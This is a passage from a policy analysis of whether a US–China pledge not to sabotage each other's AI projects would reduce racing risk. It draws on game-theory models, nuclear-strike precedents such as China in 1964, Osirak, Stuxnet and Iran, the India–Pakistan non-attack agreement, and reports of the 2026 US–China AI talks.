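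If firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, the firm that stops first has to wait with its technology frozen while its rival moves ahead and the risk of disaster continues. If the delay is long enough, neither firm may find it worthwhile to stop. Both can then race until disaster occurs, even though each would have stopped if it could see the other's progress clearly.

Faster detection does not always help. In a further version of the model, each firm suspects that the other may be a reckless type that will never stop. When trust is moderate, faster detection means a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. If both firms wait, neither stops early. Even better detection eventually solves this problem, so a modest improvement in visibility might make a race worse before a larger one makes it better.

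The same pair considered hidden progress in a second paper. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firms can speed up, slow down or pause, and each sees its rival's new capabilities only when the rival deploys them. The longer this lag, the larger the lead that a firm can build in secret before its rival responds. The effect of the lag depends on the danger:

- When the risk of disaster is low, the firms cannot sustain a slow pace at any lag.
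- At intermediate levels of risk, they can sustain it only if the lag is short enough.
- When the risk is high enough, they can sustain it at any lag, because a secret lead is not worth the danger. Racing together remains possible as well.

Neither of these firms can attack the other, but each will race if it discovers that the other has made hidden progress. The prospect of that response alone can keep both slow if each can see the other's progress well enough. Visibility therefore matters to restraint even without a threat of sabotage.

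Gan's model applies a similar idea to two countries that agree to pause. If one secretly advances, the other can restart its own programme, provided it finds out in time. In his main example, each country gets 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 3.2 from cheating undetected, and 1 from the open race that follows detection. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 if it is undetected and loses it 1.5 if it is detected. The earlier threshold, *G* / (*G* + *L*), is then 0.7 / 2.2, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating.

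That is less than half the 67% that the threat of sabotage needed when *G* was 10 and *L* was 5, because Gan assumes payoffs in which mutual restraint is valuable and secret progress adds fairly little to it. He also assumes that every reported violation is real. If a country that kept the agreement had a 20% chance of triggering a false report, and that report restarted the race, the necessary chance of detection would rise to 45%. A 32% chance deters a country from cheating only if it weighs the payoffs as it does in the model, and a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time.

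The same monitoring also becomes less useful as a pause goes on. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months even while research stops, so a country that cheats later has more of it. A follower that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch the paused leader if it cheated from the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.7 months if it began after two years. Monitoring with a 32% chance of finding a violation within 12 months has only a 17% chance of finding it within 5.7. The leader might see as much as before but have less time to act. This is a milder form of Arnold's worry about speed, and it would apply to a saboteur as well as to a government restarting its own research.

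Only one of the recent models centres on sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Adding destabilising weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation might become possible only when Root includes accumulating dangers to everyone, such as losing control of AI or letting it spread.

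In that first round, each country must decide before it can see whether the other is behaving dangerously. Sabotage is a way to get ahead and does not specifically punish or prevent a dash. In the terms above, *t* and *f* are equal, so the threat of sabotage gives neither side a reason to hold back. Both would be better off if they made a pledge and kept it, but each would be tempted to break it. Root's result therefore supports a pledge in principle but also shows why one might not last.

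These models disagree less than their results suggest. Better information helps when it lets a state respond to a rival's dash and leave a restrained rival alone, but it can do harm when it mainly shows that the race is close. None of the models is evidence of how real governments would behave, and their numbers come from assumptions.

### What outsiders can see in 2026

Outsiders can already learn a lot about the largest AI data centres. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports on a model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories. The researchers collected estimates of power, water and floor space for eleven frontier sites in the United States and China. Project Rainier, an Anthropic and Amazon site in Indiana, draws an estimated 751 megawatts and has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end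 processors. OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts.

A rival can use these figures to estimate roughly how much AI work a site can do, and an attacker can use them to choose targets. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), the paper that sets out the model, reports that Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and that debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran later threatened to destroy a $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates but did not do so. Neither account suggests that Iran was trying to stop a dash. The attacks show that a large data centre can become a target because it is valuable and within reach, whatever its owners use it for.

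Power consumption is a much weaker guide to how far a developer has automated its own research. In their second paper, Fudenberg and Koh note that AI companies often keep their internal capabilities private until they deploy a model. Outsiders may therefore not learn about a new system until some time after its developer has started using it for research.

This is a serious gap, because fully autonomous AI research is where Hendrycks and Khoja want to draw the red line. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that rivals should be able to monitor a red line and that states should communicate it clearly. MIRI adds that rivals must be able to interrupt the project in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. Rivals can monitor a data centre's size fairly well, but size does not show whether a recursion has begun. The share of research that AI performs is closer to what rivals fear, but to measure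 it they would have to rely on the developer's word or on spies.

Suppose a developer announced that AI now did 30% of its research, up from 5% a year earlier. The news might alarm a rival, but it would not show that a recursion was close, because the remaining work might be much harder to automate. If the rival treated 50% as its limit, the developer could stay below it by reclassifying work. The developer could also stop publishing the figure, and a threat to attack when the number rose too high would give it a good reason to. A pledge not to attack might help keep this information public, though it would leave the rival one fewer way to act on it.

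The United States and China probably don't see each other's AI progress equally well. Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely and doubts that American security can prevent it. In 2025, Arnold called security at Western laboratories shockingly lax and thought Chinese ones were much harder to infiltrate, partly because China's government is freer to watch its own citizens. But Chinese companies release many of their models openly, so American analysts can study them, though not the unreleased work that would matter most in a dash.

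If that is right, China sees American projects fairly clearly, while the United States sees Chinese projects fairly poorly. A Chinese pledge not to sabotage would be more likely to remove a real check, provided that Washington took the threat of Chinese sabotage seriously. An American pledge would do more to protect restrained Chinese projects from a mistaken attack. The difference would shrink if American laboratories improved their security, because the measures that keep out thieves would also make it harder for Beijing to tell whether a dash had begun.

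## What do past attacks on nuclear programmes, and pledges not to attack, show?

No state is known to have attacked a rival's AI project to stop it from racing ahead, so the closest evidence comes from nuclear weapons. States have threatened, sabotaged and bombed each other's nuclear programmes since the Second World War, and India and Pakistan have promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. The threat of attack could lead states to hold back, or it could mainly frighten them into hiding, fortifying or speeding up their programmes. There are examples of both, and some attacks seem to have slowed a programme while making the state behind it more determined.

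### The strike on China that never came

In January 1963 John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that the president considered a nuclear-armed China intolerable and wanted to be ready to act. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace what happened over the next 21 months.

American officials considered almost all the escalating measures that Hendrycks and colleagues later described for AI. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed propaganda, sabotage, blockade, air strikes and even a tactical nuclear weapon as options, but they thought overt force was unrealistic without Soviet support. In July Kennedy's envoy raised the matter in Moscow, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wasn't interested and predicted that a nuclear China would become more restrained. In September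 American officials and Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, discussed commando raids by 300 to 500 men. Kennedy asked whether China would simply shoot down their planes.

In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, became the first person to examine in detail the idea of attacking China's nuclear programme. He thought an American air attack would take too many sorties, and that a 100-man team from Taiwan could badly damage a plant but not destroy it. A successful attack, he estimated, would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with better air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson had concluded in earlier studies that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia.

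On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson agreed with his senior advisers that it was better to let China test a bomb than to attack China unprovoked. Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador once more, but the ambassador showed no interest. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

American intelligence knew little about China's nuclear programme throughout. Analysts expected a plutonium bomb and believed that a site at Baotou contained the reactor that would supply the plutonium. They thought the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was too small and behind schedule, although it had produced suitable uranium by January 1964. In August they predicted that China would not test before the end of the year. On 15 October, the day before the explosion, CIA scientists said a test could come at any time but expected it within six to eight months. Analysts learned that the bomb contained uranium only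 from its radioactive debris.

A successful raid on Baotou would therefore have left the enrichment plant standing. The United States missed the dash, as Arnold fears could happen with AI, even though its spy planes and satellites were searching for a few very large buildings.

The case is a weak test of deterrence, because the United States never clearly threatened China. Kennedy spoke publicly of taking "steps", and a well-connected columnist wrote that Kennedy had agreed in principle to stop the Chinese bomb. But when an official suggested in September 1964 that the secretary of state hint at preventive action, Robert Johnson objected. He argued that a warning could help China defeat an attack and would give Beijing a justification for its weapons. A state that wants to keep the option of a surprise attack has a reason not to make the threat that deterrence requires.

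### Did the danger make China hurry?

There is some evidence that the threat of attack led China to test its bomb sooner. According to The Star's *How China used a ‘paper tiger’* (2024), Chinese intelligence suspected by August 1964 that the Americans or the Soviets might act against China's nuclear programme. Mao Zedong responded that since the bomb was meant to intimidate, it had better go off earlier.

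Other accounts make the connection less certain. The Star dates Mao's order to 20 September, but the Chinese premier was still asking for a decision a day later, in *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong on the Nuclear Explosion* (1964). Zhou offered a test that autumn, a test the following April or May, or a longer delay on strategic grounds while China built a second set of bases. *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, ThePrint's extract from M. Taylor Fravel's history of Chinese strategy, also reports that Mao chose the earlier date because the bomb would scare people, but it does not mention fear of an attack. Zhou evidently took the danger seriously, since his *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong, et al* (1964), sent on 11 October, dealt with air defence and with moving materials and equipment before the test.

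Even if fear did decide the matter, the bomb was already nearly ready, and fear brought its test forward by about six months. That is a much smaller effect than speeding up the whole programme. But this kind of hurry would matter most in an AI race, where a government close to finishing might skip its last months of safety work.

Fear of the United States had a larger effect at the beginning. Mao launched the programme during a confrontation with Washington over islands near Taiwan in 1954–55. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) introduces documents in which Mao told his colleagues in 1956 that China needed the bomb if it did not want to be bullied. This supports the idea that insecurity drives arms races, but Mao feared American power in general, so a promise not to attack China's laboratories would have done little to reassure him.

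Robert Johnson's forecast of a cautious nuclear China proved more accurate than Kennedy's fears. By contrast, a Pentagon office warned in October 1964 that by 1980 a serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans. The United States held back from attacking China's nuclear programme partly because its officials came to believe that they could tolerate a nuclear-armed China. A government that expected superintelligence to leave it defenceless would not have that reason for restraint.

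After deciding against a strike, the Johnson administration tried to slow China with trade controls, which a non-sabotage pledge would also allow.

### What happened in Iraq after Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed would help Iraq make a nuclear bomb. Historians disagree about whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb.

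Drawing on Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer finds in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack had mixed effects. It triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but it also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build nuclear weapons. According to Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at the site.

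If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Israel attacked a state that had not yet started a weapons programme and gave it a reason to start one in secret. This resembles the earlier case in which fear of attack pushes a hesitant leader to race ahead in secret. But Saddam was reacting to an actual bombing, so Osirak is weaker evidence about whether the possibility of an attack alone would have had the same effect.

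Defenders of the raid can point out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, when it lost a war over Kuwait and had to accept inspectors. The reactor might have given it one sooner, but some researchers doubt this because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium and Iraq's foreign suppliers would probably have cut off its fuel if it had tried to make any. We can't observe what Saddam would have done without the attack, though nobody could safely assume his intentions were peaceful.

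The raid also seems to have made Iraq's work harder to detect. In the 1991 war, coalition pilots bombed Iraqi nuclear plants with limited success because their commanders did not know where all the plants were. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief from the journal International Security, warns that an attack can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

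Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in 2007 is a better case for preventive attack. Syria is not known to have rebuilt it or started another. But Syria had concentrated its effort in one place and needed foreign help, and the civil war that began in 2011 would have made recovery very difficult anyway.

### Sabotage, red lines and bombs in Iran

Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, is the nearest precedent for covertly sabotaging an AI project. Journalists and security researchers generally attribute it to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of the centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant while showing operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges (the 11% mentioned earlier) in late 2009 and early 2010.

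Estimates of the delay differ widely. Some American officials put it at 18 months to two years. Sceptics reply that Iran's output of enriched uranium kept growing, and that by 2013 it had installed about twice as many centrifuges as before. Both claims could be true. If Iran doubled its output in a period when it would otherwise have tripled it, the programme grew but still lost time. The disagreement is largely about how fast the programme would have grown without the worm, which nobody can measure.

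Stuxnet was poorly suited to deterrence. While Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts, they saw no threat to respond to. When security researchers exposed the worm in 2010, Iran learned that enemies could reach its equipment, but it kept enriching uranium.

An open threat may have done more. At the United Nations in September 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line at the point where Iran would have enough uranium enriched to 20% to make one bomb after further enrichment. Iran kept its stock below that amount, partly by converting some of the material into reactor fuel. It may have had other reasons, such as wanting negotiations to continue, but this is still one of the better examples of a state apparently respecting a red line on a dangerous technology. The red line depended on international inspectors who could weigh the uranium, and no comparable measure exists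 for how close an AI laboratory is to an intelligence recursion.

Later sabotage had the opposite result. After an explosion at Natanz in April 2021, which Iran blamed on Israel, Iran announced within days that it would enrich uranium to 60%, much closer to weapons grade. Iranian officials presented this as their answer to the attack, though they may also have been looking for an opportunity to increase pressure in negotiations over the nuclear agreement that the United States had left in 2018.

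Israel then bombed Iranian nuclear sites from 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran had had years of warning and had built an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Soon after the first strikes, Just Security's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* predicted that the strikes would cause only a slight and probably temporary delay, while making an Iranian bomb more likely in the long term. It noted that American intelligence agencies had consistently judged that Iran was on the nuclear threshold but was not building a weapon.

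An early American intelligence assessment, leaked to the press, put the delay at a few months. In July the Pentagon estimated one to two years. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. These estimates partly measure different things, since restarting some centrifuges is much easier than rebuilding everything needed to make a weapon.

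The strikes destroyed equipment that Iran's enemies could see, but they also left outsiders knowing much less about the programme. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and in late 2025 the agency still could not verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a stockpile that outsiders had previously been able to count. With further enrichment, that would be enough for around ten bombs.

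Supporters of the threat might say that it kept Iran just short of a bomb for years, while critics might say that Iran held back from building one and its enemies bombed it anyway. Both readings are plausible, but the second is more worrying for deterrence, because other states might conclude that stopping just short of a bomb is the most dangerous position. The three countries fought again in 2026, which makes it even harder to tell what the first strikes achieved.

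### What the quantitative studies found

Famous cases can mislead, so *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every known instance between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. The paper tests statistically which conditions made states more likely to do either.

States were more likely to attack a country's nuclear programme, or consider attacking it, when they had previously fought that country, when its government was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held attackers back. States accepted serious consequences if they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave more aggressively once it had them.

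Another team later re-ran the original data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of past violent conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. An estimate nearly three times its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance alone if the model is sound. The check confirms the calculation, but it can't establish that past conflict causes attacks.

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), a summary for general readers, Fuhrmann and Kreps reported that most attacks on nuclear facilities came during wars already under way. Only two had come in peacetime, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on the facilities of non-nuclear states since 1941 and calls them relatively rare.

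The two scholars thought in 2012 that an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. Israel attacked in 2025, after the two countries had exchanged direct fire twice in the previous year or so. The attack was therefore reasonably consistent with the theory.

Their companion study, *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann), asked whether attacks work. The 2012 summary reports that some did hinder the target's ability to build a bomb. They were more likely to do so when:

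- the target had concentrated its facilities in one place;
- the attacker knew where all the important facilities were;
- the programme depended on foreign suppliers, who might withdraw after an attack, as France did after Osirak;
- the target lacked the experts to rebuild quickly.

Iran met few of these conditions in 2012, and an American or Chinese AI project would meet only some of them today. The largest data centres are easy to find, and Chinese developers still want foreign chips. But both countries have many sites and many skilled engineers, and an attacker who knew the location of every building might still not know which one held the crucial work.

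These studies help to show when states carry out threats and what happens next, but they do not measure how much restraint the threats produced beforehand, which matters for judging a pledge. Fuhrmann and Kreps set out to explain attacks, and if the threat of attack works well there may be nothing to attack. Their data could easily miss a government that quietly abandoned a weapons programme, or never began one, because it feared bombing.

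The finding about retaliation also doesn't settle whether China would dare to attack an American AI project. Nearly all the states that suffered attacks had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but Wildeford and Delaney's doubts are about an attack on the United States, which has thousands.

### India and Pakistan's promise

India and Pakistan made the best-known pledge not to attack nuclear sites after they had already fought three wars. In the 1980s Pakistan feared that India would copy the Osirak raid and bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. The two countries' leaders reached a verbal understanding in 1985, their governments signed an agreement on 31 December 1988, and it came into force in January 1991.

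Each side promises not to undertake, encourage or take part in any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. The agreement covers civilian and military sites, including reactors, enrichment plants, fuel factories and stores of radioactive material. Every 1 January since 1992, through several crises, the two governments have exchanged lists of their installations with the latitude and longitude of each.

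The agreement does not provide for inspections, and neither side can check that the other's list is complete. Each reportedly left out an enrichment facility in the first exchange. Still, the lists create a modest incentive to be honest, because a commander who does not know about an undeclared plant might attack it by accident. If the agreement collapsed, however, a list of protected sites would also serve as a list of targets. The lists do not cover what happens inside the buildings, so they do little to show how fast a rival is advancing.

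The promise survived four days of fighting in May 2025, when India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft. India hit several Pakistani air bases, including one near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Rumours spread that it had also struck an underground nuclear site, but India denied this and the IAEA reported no release of radiation from any Pakistani nuclear facility. The two governments exchanged lists again the following January.

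It is hard to know how much of that restraint came from the agreement. Both countries have openly had nuclear weapons since 1998, and an attack on a reactor could spread radiation across the border or start a nuclear war. They would probably have avoided each other's reactors without a written promise. The agreement may have helped slightly by reassuring worried officials or by making clear which sites were off limits. It does show that bitter rivals can make such a promise and carry out a small act of compliance every year, even during a war, without inspectors.

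Both states also went on building nuclear weapons. They tested them within weeks of each other in 1998, and outside analysts estimated that each had between 170 and 180 warheads in early 2025. A supporter of deterrence might say that this is what happens when rivals give up the option of attack.

That explanation does not fit the timing very well. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974. Pakistan's programme was well advanced when the two sides signed, and in October 1990, before the agreement took effect, the American president could no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device. India's ability to bomb Kahuta had not stopped Pakistan by then. Both countries also had strong motives that the agreement did not change. Pakistan wanted to offset India's larger army, and India was worried about China as well as Pakistan.

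Showing that the pledge caused the build-up would require evidence that fear of attack had been slowing the two programmes and that they sped up because the fear had gone. A before-and-after comparison cannot provide this. The pledge may have made Pakistan a little more comfortable about expanding its plants, but without it both states might have built more weapons and put them on higher alert. The history supports the narrower conclusion that a pledge not to attack will not end an arms race if the reasons for the race remain.

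### Where data centres differ from reactors

Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres in March 2026 confirm that a state can hit such sites, but they provide little evidence about deterrence. Iran is not known to have demanded that anyone slow down AI research, and if companies now build fewer data centres in the Gulf, they may build more in safer places instead.

Companies also own most of the sites a saboteur would want to disable. Iraq and Iran ran their nuclear programmes as state projects, so their governments decided what to build and how to respond to an attack. An American AI company answers to investors and customers, rents computers in several countries and may not tell its own government everything. A foreign government that threatened an attack would have to influence the company or persuade Washington to restrain it. But a company that loses a data centre also loses the income from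 it, so an attack might hurt the company more than the loss of an unfinished reactor hurts a government.

AI developers can also recover from damage more easily than nuclear scientists. Enriched uranium takes years to accumulate and cannot be copied, whereas a laboratory can copy a model's weights to another site in hours.

Speed also makes the nuclear record harder to apply to AI. American officials debated what to do about China's programme for 21 months, and the day before China's test they were still wrong about its date. If an intelligence recursion took only a few months, a debate that long would end too late to affect the outcome. But a short delay would also matter more. Robert Johnson thought a delay of four or five years was too short to justify attacking China, but in the running case a one-year delay would erase the leader's advantage.

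Nuclear programmes also pass some clear thresholds. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched to 20% or 60%, and seismometers can detect a test on the other side of the world. Even so, governments misread the evidence about China and Iraq, and they would have much less evidence about the gradual automation of AI research.

The greatest difference is that the likely targets of AI sabotage already have nuclear weapons. Iraq, Syria and Iran did not, and neither did China when Kennedy considered attacking it. The closest precedent is from August 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border. Burr and Richelson note that Moscow threatened action against China's nuclear forces, though it is still unclear whether the Soviet leaders meant it. The threat may have had some effect, because China agreed to border talks that autumn, but China also carried out two more nuclear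 tests in September. The Soviet Union did not attack, even though China had been a nuclear power for less than five years and had a tiny arsenal by comparison. A government thinking of bombing an American or Chinese data centre today would face a far more dangerous opponent than the Soviet Union did in 1969.

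## Would a pledge be believed, and what restraint would remain?

A pledge to renounce sabotage changes nothing unless the leader believes it, because a leader that still fears sabotage has the same reasons as before to hide its project and to hesitate before a dash. But complete belief would remove the restraint along with the fear, so anyone who wants to calm the leader without freeing it to dash needs a pledge that the leader only partly believes.

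A follower that pledges not to sabotage the leader may still be able to do so, because the pledge doesn't remove its means of sabotage. The leader therefore has to judge when the follower would break the pledge.

### When would the follower break its promise?

Suppose the follower counts domination by the leader as a loss of 100 and thinks sabotage would prevent it half the time. It puts the cost of sabotage, mainly the risk of war, at 5. If *d* is the chance that the leader will otherwise dominate it, sabotage is worth

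50 × *d* − 5

The follower therefore attacks once *d* rises above 10%. Breaking a pledge adds a further penalty, since other governments would trust the follower less and might impose sanctions. If that penalty is 10, the follower attacks only when *d* is above 30%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a pledge could plausibly restrain the follower during ordinary AI work and minor scares, then fail as the leader nears a decisive strategic advantage.

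Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and James Fearon and Robert Powell developed much of the theory. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, by the AI policy researchers Patell and Guest, Powell showed that a coming shift in power can turn bargaining into war even when both sides have complete information.

For example, two states dispute something worth 100 a year for ten years. If the follower attacks now, it expects to win half of the total, or 500, minus 100 for the cost of fighting, which leaves 400. If it waits a year, the leader will be so strong that the follower can keep only a tenth of what remains. Even if the leader gives up the whole 100 this year, the follower ends up with 100 + 90 = 190, so it prefers to fight. An equal split for all ten years would give each side 500, which is better for both than war. But the follower knows that the leader would have no reason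 to keep sharing after the first year.

The leader should therefore trust the follower's promise not to attack only as much as the follower trusts the leader's promise not to exploit its victory.

This is partly good for deterrence. The table uses the earlier case, in which the follower sees the leader's progress clearly, a successful dash is worth 10, and the leader loses 5 if sabotaged.

| What the leader believes about the pledge | Chance of sabotage if it dashes | Chance of sabotage if it holds back | Value of dashing | Value of holding back | Leader's choice |
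|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is worthless | 0.9 | 0.1 | −3.5 | −0.5 | Holds back |
| The follower would probably break it to stop a dash | 0.8 | 0.05 | −2 | −0.25 | Holds back |
| There is a one-in-four chance that the follower will keep it, whatever happens | 0.675 | 0.075 | −0.125 | −0.375 | Dashes |
| The follower will always keep it | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Dashes |

A leader that trusts the follower in quiet times but not in a crisis still holds back, and has slightly less to fear while holding back. Trusting the follower in all circumstances is more dangerous, because even a one-in-four chance that it will always keep its word is just enough to make the dash worthwhile.

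The reassurance in the second row is modest because a restrained leader mostly has to fear honest mistakes. A follower that mistakes ordinary research for a dash will think it has good reason to break its pledge. The pledge helps only if it makes the follower wait for better evidence, and a follower that can see little of the leader's project may not be able to get any.

### Can a state make its promise credible?

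Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if advanced AI made that easy. This promise differs from a non-sabotage pledge because it covers what the leading state would do after winning, whereas a non-sabotage pledge covers what either state does to the other's project beforehand. But the two promises face similar obstacles.

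Sending a costly signal can make a promise credible. Mobilising troops in a crisis is expensive, which suggests that a government is serious, and it also leaves the government better prepared to fight. Another kind of costly signal is "tying hands", in which a state arranges to face consequences later if it breaks its word. A president might publicly vow to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that voters and foreign governments would hold it against him if he broke the vow.

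Advanced AI makes such signals less convincing. Consequences serious enough to restrain a state today may look trivial once AI has made that state far richer and stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. An aggressive government could make promises, wait until it had a decisive advantage and then break them. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it. Foreign governments punish cheats in later dealings, but they may have little influence left by then.

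The power shift problem affects a follower's pledge not to sabotage in much the same way. The threat of sanctions next year does little to deter a government that expects to be at its rival's mercy by then. So reputation restrains both the leader and the follower least in the months before the leader gains a decisive advantage.

The type shift problem is that intentions change, either because new people take office or because the same people change their minds. In September 2026 Trump was reluctant to add guardrails on AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two months later he announced joint guardrails with Xi. This shift was toward caution, but a Chinese official would have to allow for a later shift away from it.

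A state can remove an option altogether instead of relying on its future intentions. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee, meaning an action that would make it difficult or impossible to trample rivals afterward. The measures they consider include hardware mechanisms to prevent AI systems with certain capabilities, and more speculative devices that depend on technology nobody has yet.

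It is hard to see how a state could prove it had given up the ability to sabotage a rival's AI project. It cannot show that it has dismissed all its hackers, and it wants to keep its missiles for other purposes. The rival can remove the option by hardening its project against attack, but this would also remove whatever deterrence would have survived the pledge.

Still, a promise can prevent an attack without being fully convincing. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to gain one, and whether it would use that advantage to trample anybody. Suppose the follower thinks each of these has a 50% chance, given the ones before it. The chance of being trampled is then 12.5%, above the 10% threshold at which the follower attacks in the earlier example. If an American promise lowers the last probability to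 30%, the overall chance falls to 7.5% and the follower does not attack. If the follower expects to catch up eventually, the promise only has to last until then.

This is a reasonable answer to Hendrycks and Khoja's view that states can't trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest accept that it works least well for a follower that is already sure of all three dangers. Such a follower is also the most likely to attack.

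### Could the two promises be exchanged?

An obvious bargain would be for the leader to promise not to dominate the follower in exchange for the follower's promise not to sabotage the leader. Each promise would address what the other side fears most.

The follower would have to start keeping its promise immediately, while the leader's promise would matter only after the leader had won and nobody could enforce it. The follower might therefore keep its promise and get nothing in return.

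A mutual pledge not to sabotage would still favor the leader, because the follower needs sabotage more. Suppose that when both sides can sabotage, the leader has a 60% chance of reaching superintelligence first and the follower has 40%. If neither can, the leader's head start matters more and the odds become 80% to 20%, so the pledge halves the follower's chance of winning. The follower might still sign if it cared more about avoiding war than about winning, but that would be hard for a government that thinks losing would end its independence.

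Inspections or limits on the leader's own research would make a better offer, because the follower could check them at once. Patell and Guest argue that such concessions can serve the leader's own interests, since it benefits from avoiding a war. They note that at some points in the Cold War the United States put stability ahead of the ability to win a nuclear war when designing its nuclear forces. But American leaders did not think that a few more months of effort would end the competition for good. A leader in the AI race that expected to win soon would be less willing to wait.

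### Promises that a state would keep anyway

Some promises avoid the commitment problem because nobody is tempted to break them. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons is probably an example, since each country is safer keeping humans in charge even if it cannot inspect the other's nuclear command system.

In November 2026, Trump and Xi reached an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. It covers much more but has a weaker basis. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, only Bessent gave an official account of it, and no written statement after the talks included it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A state could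 then gradually stop keeping the promise without deciding to break it.

A leader would give up fairly little by making a parallel declaration about sabotage. If it is a year ahead and its rival has nuclear weapons, it has little reason to attack the rival's data centres and some reason to reassure it. The declaration would calm the follower a little but would not restrain the leader's own project. The follower's pledge would matter more, but the follower would probably want something in return.

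### What the US–China talks have produced

A pledge, or a substitute for one, is most likely to emerge from the talks between Washington and Beijing, which began within a trade negotiation. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that the two countries had just held their first dialogue on AI during a round of economic consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

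At their summit that week, Trump and Xi established a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was to take place "by November", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' texts, which differ slightly. The Chinese one has "in November" instead of "by November" and refers to AI rather than "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

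Neither government has said much about how the channel would work. According to a Greek report, InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the two sides would share.

Bessent was more specific on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, The Straits Times reported. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. According to China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account also reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan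 for a relationship of "strategic stability", but it does not mention the new dialogue.

By late November the process had produced a first conversation, an agreement to set up a channel, an unwritten understanding about military decisions and a promise of future guardrails. None of these accounts describes a separate November session of the dialogue, so the leaders' meeting may have been the exchange both governments had in mind. The accounts also don't mention attacks on AI projects, but officials could have discussed the subject in private, and it would be awkward to announce.

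An incident channel could still help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. But it would not stop either government from racing ahead, and the one in the lead could use the channel to deny that it was doing so.

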